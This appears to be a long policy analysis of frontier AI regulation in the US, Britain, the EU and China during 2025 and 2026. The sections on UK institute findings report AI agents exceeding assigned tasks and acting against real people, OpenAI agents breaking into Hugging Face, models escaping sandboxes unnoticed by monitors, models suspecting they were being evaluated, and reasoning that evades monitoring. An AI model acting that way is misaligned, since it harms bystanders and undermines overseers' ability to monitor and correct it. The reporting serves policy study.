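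Part of the problem was that there was no agreed way to measure how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting a scale with four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. Anthropic thinks no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so such a scale would give officials a better reason to intervene than the mere existence of one.

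### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, citing The Information, reported that officials would approve the early customers case by case.

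OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the most powerful version as better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI complied with the request because it expected this to be the quickest way to a general release, but it objected to such a process becoming the long-term default because it kept good tools from people who defend computer systems.

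The administration cleared the model on 7 July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and OpenAI released it to the public two days later, after a 13-day limited release. The delay was modest for security checks, though expensive for a company competing to sell the best model.

Later that month CNBC reported that officials were going further and deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The report, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also quotes a White House official denying that the government approves private companies' releases.

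The 60 days ran out at the start of August, and the White House announced that the voluntary framework was complete. It planned to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that these include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covered and whether a company in the programme could still share a model with a foreign government.

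The new arrangements differ from Biden's 2023 order in what triggers them, what they allow the government to do and how much the public can see.

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) | Practice in June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations of training, with a lower figure for biological models | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | Officials' concern about a particular model |
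| Duty on developers | Report training runs, security measures and test results | None | Anthropic had to exclude foreign users; OpenAI agreed to a request |
| Power over release | None | None | Export controls, and reported approval of early customers |
| Dangers named | Weapons, hacking and evasion of human control | Hacking | Hacking |
| What the public could see | The threshold and the duties | The order, but not the threshold or the framework | Company statements and press reports |

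### Is this licensing in practice?

On paper, American AI developers don't need permission to release a model and would break no law by ignoring the framework. Under an ordinary licensing system, by contrast, a company knows what it must do to get permission to sell its product and breaks the law if it sells without it.

But developers have to consider what happened to Anthropic. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, mentions a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The government then used export controls to force it off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI received its own request and accepted it. The Center for American Progress, where Conner works, argues that the threat of similar treatment makes the programme voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American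 Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, agrees and adds that even the administration does not seem to know which safety standards would satisfy it.

They are right about the most capable models. A company that expects to lose access to its customers if it refuses a request needs the government's permission, whatever the order calls it. The claim is less convincing for the industry as a whole. It relies mainly on two short cases within a month, and Sacks has said that the review should apply only to large advances in hacking ability. The published evidence does not show how often officials have delayed a model since July, because neither they nor the companies have to disclose delays.

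The current arrangement is in some ways worse for developers than licensing, because a licensing system would have published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. Some people in the industry began to miss Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Secrecy also favours the big companies that have seen the framework, because start-ups can't prepare for a test they know nothing about. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the text published.

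The government can reasonably keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass or fail on purpose, and hackers might learn which techniques worry the NSA. These risks do not justify hiding the procedure, the deadlines or the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, similarly criticizes the "hidden, black-boxed" evaluations.

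### The legal objections

The Commerce Department did not publish its June directive or state its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under this act, officials can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. They have often sent such letters to chip makers about particular Chinese customers. The Anthropic directive was unprecedented in covering every foreigner in the world, and it applied to models that had not previously been subject to export controls.

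Being Canadian is a weak reason to treat a student in Boston who uses Fable to debug an app as a possible contributor to weapons of mass destruction. The government could argue that it had no way to know which of hundreds of millions of users were dangerous, but that argument would apply to almost any capable model, and accepting it would turn an export law into a general power over AI.

A permanent system would face constitutional problems too. Courts might require Congress to clearly grant a power of such economic importance, and the First Amendment might protect some of what developers and users create with a model. A rule limited to dangerous abilities would be easier to defend than one that affected what a model could say. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, also objects that Trump's order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses the normal rulemaking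 process, in which agencies usually have to publish a proposal, invite comments and give reasons that a court can examine.

Without those protections, officials could punish a company for political reasons and call it security. That suspicion is stronger here because the Pentagon was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, although allies of the administration denied any connection. OpenAI also had to limit a model, which suggests that hacking was a real concern and not just an excuse. But the government may still have treated the two companies unequally, since OpenAI received a request before its launch and Anthropic received an order after it.

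### Did an emergency justify it?

The defence of the government's conduct is fairly strong. Mythos had shown that AI could find serious flaws much faster than people could repair them. An attacker with the same ability might shut down a hospital or a payment system, and no later court ruling would undo the damage. Congress had given no agency a specific power to stop a dangerous release, so officials relied on an existing one. They also lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards.

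Even some critics accept part of this. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law. The dispute is therefore mostly about who should hold this power and under what rules, rather than whether it should exist.

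The emergency excuses the government's conduct in the first few days more than in the months that followed. The government had known about Mythos since at least early April and had been working on an order for weeks. It issued the export controls only ten days after promising a voluntary process, before anyone could have built one. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without an orderly procedure, officials would improvise under pressure and probably overreach. By August the agencies had finished the framework, so haste no longer excused keeping its procedures secret.

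The administration's cuts to CISA also seem inconsistent with fear of a wave of AI-assisted hacking. By June it had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, and it wanted to cut the agency's budget by another $700 million. CISA is one of the three agencies in charge of the new benchmark and has to help civilian agencies repair their networks.

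Still, the June controls hurt American industry more than anything the administration had previously done about AI safety. For more than two weeks, officials kept one of the country's best models from paying customers at home and abroad, and barred foreign researchers at a leading American lab from using it. They did this while saying that the American lead mattered above all else. The controls are thus a case of a government accepting harm to its own industry because of a catastrophic risk. They weakened the lead only slightly, though, because Anthropic could keep training new models and its American staff could presumably still work on Fable.

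### Hacking, not misalignment

In the published order, Trump defined a covered frontier model entirely by its "advanced cyber capabilities". The definition leaves out biological weapons, which his 2025 Action Plan covered, as well as deception and the evasion of human control, which were in Biden's order. The AI Now Institute judged from press leaks that the secret framework does not address many core concerns about AI safety either.

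Work on cybersecurity overlaps somewhat with work on loss of control. An AI system trying to escape its operators would probably need to break into computers, so a test of hacking ability also measures part of what would make loss of control dangerous. NSA staff with a month's access might notice a model behaving deceptively. Better-defended networks would also be harder for a runaway system to take over. But a test of ability does not show how a model will use it, and a model that hacks poorly could still mislead its developers in ways that matter.

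The timing is an even bigger problem, because the review takes place shortly before a developer shares a model with outsiders, when the company may already have been using it for months. In July OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which shows that a model can do harm before release. If companies use unreleased models to build their successors, a flaw could also spread from one generation to the next without a government reviewer seeing it. A rule aimed at misalignment would need to cover training and internal use.

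Officials also used "alignment" in a different sense from safety researchers. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. A model whose abilities were kept from foreign enemies could be aligned in Lutnick's sense and still be misaligned in the sense that worries safety researchers.

The FTC may come closer to addressing the problem. It began an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer and sought documents about safety incidents and safeguards, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and people at other AI companies. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could punish a company that misled customers about its safeguards. This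 would encourage honesty about past incidents, but it would not give officials the power to inspect a model before it caused an incident.

### Company leaders ask for a slower pace

By autumn, some people building frontier AI wanted much more than a hacking test. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call, although Musk had reportedly helped to delay a voluntary review in May.

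The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House that month was far more limited, with no penalties and no limit on speed. That was consistent with Trump's position in May, when he was willing to consider a review only if it did not threaten the American lead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law requiring frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their labs. The law would let the government block risky training runs and would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and companies could continue other work during the wait.

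These proposals would cover the stages that Order 14409 does not. Evaluators inside a lab could look for misalignment while a model was still in training, and the waiting period would give them time to do so before the model influenced its successor. The waiting period is also one of the first concrete proposals for using part of a lead to improve safety. If the United States were six months ahead, as in Gan's example, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a third to a half of that lead, assuming that Chinese companies continued at full speed. The loss might be smaller because followers learn from the leader, and larger if every new generation of models required another wait.

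Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that the leading companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. This concern is fair, since Amodei's company is among the leaders and a rival trying to catch up might suffer more from a delay. But it also applies to the framework Sacks had accepted in June, which big companies could read and most of their competitors could not. A public law with a high threshold would help incumbents less than a secret arrangement, and the proposed wait would most affect whichever company had the strongest model.

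The companies' request is also a good test of the argument that a government can end a race among its own companies by binding them all. In autumn 2026 several company leaders publicly asked for a slowdown, which removed one of the usual obstacles. Washington still could not bind China, which remained a competitor, but most of the measures on Amodei's list, such as risk assessments and outside testing, would take little time.

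Congress could build on several early attempts at federal rules, including the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, had separately suggested that the government accredit private organisations to work inside frontier labs, much like Amodei's evaluators. Conner wants any law to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. That would keep the emergency power officials used in June but require them to explain its use. Congress had not passed any of these proposals by the end of November, so the government would still have to handle the next dangerous model through a voluntary process backed by export controls.

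## Britain and the European Union, 2025 to 2026: oversight without the lead

Neither Britain nor the European Union hosts one of the leading independent AI companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and France's Mistral is well behind the leaders. An AI catastrophe would hurt Europeans as much as anyone, but they would lose less business if frontier development slowed. If competition makes governments careless, then Britain and the EU should be strict. The EU has passed the world's most demanding law on frontier AI. Britain has built one of the largest government testing institutes, but three successive prime ministers have left the institute without legal power over the companies whose models it tests.

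### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris summit statement, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In its announcement, reprinted in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the government promised closer work with the national security agencies and argued that the institute would raise public confidence in AI and so help the economy grow.

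Kyle's examples did not include loss of control, and the US government made a similar omission when it renamed its own institute that June. AI Now objected to a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which it saw as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of frontier AI. The timing also suggests that ministers wanted to sound more like the Trump administration.

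However, the research changed much less than the name. UK AISI kept testing whether models could copy themselves or hide their abilities, and in May 2026 it published a long study of how people might lose the ability to oversee AI systems. It could do this partly because it was well funded. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute had roughly 100 staff and £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year. Even spread over ten years, the British funding would be nearly five times as much annually.

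UK AISI survived the change of governing party in 2024 and another change of prime minister in 2026. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up pay packages worth millions at AI companies to work there.

The same ministers were courting those companies. On the day of the renaming, the government signed its non-binding agreement with Anthropic. Later that year, Kyle said Britain "must think like the US, not act like the USSR" (*Peter Kyle's Mansion House speech 2025*). By April 2026 his successor, Liz Kendall, was more worried about dependence. She wanted to back more British technology companies and develop a plan for AI hardware, according to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026).

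Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. In the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), committee chair Chi Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest.

### What the institute has found

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of two years of testing on more than 30 systems. The institute found rapid progress in every area it measured.

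| Task | Earlier success rate | Success rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Simplified tests of self-replication | 5% (2023) | 60% |

The length of hacking tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. In biology, people without scientific training who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. That is a large effect, although writing a procedure is easier than carrying it out.

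Safeguards had improved too. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, though they still found weaknesses in every system. The institute had no evidence of models trying, unprompted, to copy themselves or underperform on purpose, so in 2025 the worry about loss of control was based more on models' capabilities than on their observed actions.

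That distinction became harder to rely on in 2026. In August, UK AISI reported that agents in one of its own hacking tests had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. Its testers had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. It resumed most of its work around the start of October. The incident shows that a government tester can cause the kind of accident it exists to prevent, which is a reason to regulate testing as well as sales.

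On 1 December the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Earlier networks contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but this one did not. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that a typical success cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, against $429 with its predecessor. The institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to last much longer.

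Real attackers would face more obstacles. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. But someone who stole a model or jailbroke it could remove the safeguards, and few hospitals or councils have networks as well protected as Zero Energy.

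The next day's findings bear more directly on loss of control. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by checking its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

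One problem is that models can now reason with less written down. According to ifeng Tech's *Has AI Learned Mental Arithmetic and How to Dodge Monitors?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving out particular thoughts when told to, but they struggle to do so over very long stretches of reasoning.

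Another experiment asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. The test measured whether a model could escape when told to, and the refusals are mildly reassuring about whether it would. But the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that in another test the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, which makes good behaviour in tests hard to interpret.

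### Access by invitation

UK AISI still has no right to see a model. According to The New York Times, it receives no information about how companies train their best models, so it has to infer a great deal from how the models behave. It may have only a short time with a model, and it can't delay a release. Its staff tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. The institute later agreed that the results supported OpenAI's rating of the model's hacking ability as "Critical".

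Voluntary access has worked better than one might expect. When Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Companies cooperate because UK AISI's experts find faults that the companies can then fix. A regulator with legal power to inspect models but without such experts might learn less.

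But the arrangement gives the institute a reason to avoid annoying the companies. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. There is little sign that it has softened its public findings, and the December results were blunt. But it keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't fully check this.

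Britain's access to frontier models also depends on the US government. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models applied to British officials as well as other foreigners, and the secret framework that followed may also restrict sharing with foreign governments. Britain could therefore lose access through a decision it had no say in, even if every company wanted to cooperate.

### The bill that kept receding

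Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the aim in softer words in that month's King's Speech, which set out its plans for legislation. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration.

In their answers to Parliament, ministers gradually backed away from the promise to legislate. In March 2025, the junior minister Feryal Clark said the government was "clear in its ambition" to legislate on the most powerful systems (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When an MP asked that July whether UK AISI would get statutory powers, Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). Lloyd gave the Lords much the same answer in October (*AI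 Security Institute*, 2025), and ministers were still defending that approach in 2026.

Regulation at the point of use means a financial regulator supervises a bank's AI and a medical regulator supervises a hospital's. This is a sensible way to handle a biased loan decision. But it does very little about a model that breaks into other people's computers while its developer is still testing it, because no bank or hospital is using the model yet.

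Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, the same month as the incident involving OpenAI's agents. In September Onwurah asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both Houses, called for a wide-ranging AI law and a single regulator with power to enforce it, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, so its bill might not do much about catastrophic risk.

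In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British protections, including no statutory access to models, no mandatory incident reports and no power to stop dangerous systems.

Burnham answered on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the other Commons committees. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called this a dangerous tipping point. The day before, the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him a letter on the risks. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the Institute's warning that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

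Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Burnham wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
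- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He also created a cabinet committee on AI and pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. He asked the companies for transparency and offered them the institute's help with evaluations. A British AI law would have to wait because the government wants international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

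The first guardrail is much stronger than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. If nobody knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers intend, a government that took the guardrail literally would have to forbid some models until somebody worked out how. Burnham did not draw that conclusion, and the other G20 members may prefer to treat the guardrail as an aspiration.

There is a decent case for seeking international agreement before legislating at home. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain lacks Washington's direct influence over the AI industry, the European Union's market power and China's economic weight. An American company that disliked a British law could release its models in Britain late or not at all, and might stop inviting UK AISI to test them. Krasodomski (2026) adds in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Burnham's plan needs the United States and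 China to take part, and no British statute could bind either.

This argument works better against licensing than against modest duties. The largest developers already have to report serious incidents to California and the EU, so sending Britain a copy would take almost no extra work. A right of access would also give the testing Britain already does a firmer legal basis. In 2023 Sunak could say that the government did not understand the technology well enough to legislate, but his successors have an institute that has tested more than 30 systems.

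Britain's lack of an AI bill is more likely to reflect the government's fear of offending Washington, and its reluctance to discourage investment by the companies its growth plans rely on, than public opposition. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, cites polls that find support for regulation as high as 89 per cent. Most voters probably care more about other issues, but a government that wanted a bill would not have to overcome their opposition.

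### How the European AI Act works

The AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the Union's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American and Californian thresholds.

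A company with such a model has to:

1. tell the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of knowing that it will;
2. test the model, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce its systemic risks;
3. protect the model and the computers it runs on against hackers;
4. report serious incidents, and what it is doing about them, without undue delay.

The company can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to belong in the class, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also add a smaller model if its abilities or reach justify it. This corrects some of the faults of a threshold based only on computation.

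The duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice, published in July 2025. A company that follows the code can show more simply that it obeys the law. The safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must decide in advance what level of risk they would accept, and give the Commission a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days.

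OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that refuse must still comply with the Act, but they have to prove compliance in some other way and may get more questions from the Commission.

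The Act would fill several of the gaps that British MPs identified.

| Gap in Britain | What the EU has for the largest models |
|---|---|
| Statutory access to models | The Commission can demand documents, and access to evaluate a model itself |
| Safety evidence before release | A report to the Commission, for companies that follow the code |
| Mandatory incident reports | Yes |
| Power to stop | The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
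| Safeguards for irreversible release | Open-weight models above the threshold have the same safety duties, but there is no separate approval |
| Controls on training and internal use | Partial, since the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market |

Fines under the EU AI Act can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3 per cent is $300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Act is therefore the only one of these regimes whose fines alone could make a leading company regret breaking a safety rule. But the Commission gained this power only in August 2026, and developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

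The law also has a large exemption for AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because member states kept those matters for themselves. Even the strictest governments in this comparison left their own armed forces and intelligence agencies out of the rules, which matches the state-security expectation.

### What Brussels gave up

Competitive pressure did affect European policy. In November 2023, as legislators were finishing the Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a start-up to consider, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. The three governments failed to remove the binding duties, but the strictest duties ended up covering only the largest models.

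Pressure to loosen the EU's AI rules grew in 2025. In February the European Commission abandoned a proposed law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began on time.

It conceded more that November by proposing to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to a delay. The delay mostly helps companies that use AI in ordinary business, many of them European. Frontier developers, most of them American, still have almost all the same duties.

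Officials may have kept the frontier rules because the risks were growing, and delayed the others because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. A more cynical possibility is that they found it easier to be strict with foreign companies. These motives would lead to different decisions only if a European company reached the frontier and asked for relief.

### New Delhi, Paris and New York

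Governments issued more international declarations in 2026, but few were willing to accept specific duties, as before. The fourth AI summit, held in New Delhi in February, focused on development and access. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its closing declaration, which relied on voluntary initiatives. The United States had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier, but it could endorse this text without taking on any obligations. Michael Kratsios, the head of its delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

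On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside tests "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the agreement has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The shared alerts could still be useful, because a fault in one company's agents may well exist in another's.

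Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Nearly every country belongs to the United Nations, so such a framework could include the countries that were absent from Paris. But Guterres cannot compel anyone to negotiate, and the United States, whose companies lead in AI, had already rejected the idea in New Delhi.

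Burnham's compact would fall between the two. The G20 includes the United States, China and the European Union, so an agreement there would matter more than the Paris Call but would be harder to reach. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker. Britain's lack of a leading AI company helps it in that role, but its closeness to Washington may not.

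### Does strictness rise with distance from the lead?

The European Union seems at first to support the claim. Of the four main powers covered here, it has the weakest AI companies and the toughest law. The claim also fits France and Germany, which had promising start-ups and were among the governments that wanted lighter rules in 2023.

Britain is the obvious counterexample. It is about as far from the lead as the European Union, but it relies entirely on the goodwill of frontier developers. California is another, because it is home to most of the leading companies and still passed a law on catastrophic risk before Congress or the British Parliament did. China is behind the United States, and its binding rules mostly concern content.

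Most other countries are further from the lead than any of these, and few have strict rules. When the World Internet Conference assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Being behind may remove a reason to oppose rules, but a government still needs officials who understand the technology and a market too valuable for companies to leave.

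Leverage explains the European cases better. The European Union has about 450 million consumers and long experience of regulating foreign technology companies, so developers will probably meet its demands. Britain has roughly 70 million people and relies on American companies and intelligence, so its ministers make requests instead of demands. California can be strict because the companies are already there and would find it costly to leave.

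A government with a decisive lead in AI would have more leverage over its own developers than the European Union has, and could test their models without anyone's permission. It would also have much more to lose by slowing them down. The EU's law shows that a government can write and begin to enforce serious rules on catastrophic risk. But the EU has never had to weigh such rules against a lead of its own, so its law is weak evidence that a government would adopt them if they threatened its lead. The best European evidence on that question is from 2023, when France tried to exempt its one promising AI company, which was far behind the leading developers, from binding rules.

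## Chip controls and AI talks between Washington and Beijing, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022, American governments have used chip controls to keep China behind in AI, giving up billions of dollars in sales, though they have tried to win back some of the lost profit. Since 2023, they have also discussed the dangers of AI with Beijing. These talks test whether Washington will slow AI development for the sake of safety, and by early December 2026 it had not measurably done so.

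### How the controls work

Developers need tens of thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, and often more to run it for customers. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones. TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from ASML, a Dutch company. All three depend on American technology, and Washington claims the right to license sales of foreign products made with it. The Commerce Department can therefore decide what a Taiwanese factory sells to a Chinese laboratory.

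Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Published weights are a poor chokepoint because their developer has already lost control of them. Chips are a much better one because very few companies can make them and they can't be downloaded. But chip controls work slowly, since Chinese companies kept the chips they already had, and smugglers have evaded them. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between ten thousand and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024.

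The rules score a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800 that Commerce set in October 2022.

At first a powerful chip needed an export licence only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia reduced that speed and sold China the A800 and then the H800, which was otherwise as powerful as its best chip. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train the model behind its breakthrough. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-speed condition and added a limit on performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new rules.

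| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 3.4 | Unrestricted until October 2023 |
| H20 | About 2,400 | 4.0 | Unrestricted until April 2025, then under licence |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 4.8 | Under licence, following a decision in December 2025 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | 8.0 | Barred |

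The H200's official score is nearly seven times the H20's. The score understates the H20's usefulness, however, because much of the time needed to generate an answer is spent fetching data from memory, and the H20's memory is fast. Developers now also train models by having them attempt huge numbers of problems, so a chip that runs models well is useful for training too.

### From a bigger lead to a share of the sales

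Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Earlier administrations had sought only to stay a couple of generations ahead. The Commerce Department issued the first rules three weeks later, citing China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. The aims were therefore to preserve a lead and weaken a rival's armed forces, and preventing loss of control over AI was not among them. The 2023 update had the same aims and extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries to stop Chinese buyers from using intermediaries.

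Biden's last big chip policy, the diffusion rule, had more to do with safety. Commerce issued it a week before he left office in January 2025. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out. The rule would also have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and security standards for foreign data centres that wanted large numbers of chips. These provisions would have made dangerous models harder to steal, but the rule's main purpose was still to keep most of the world's AI computing in the United States and allied countries.

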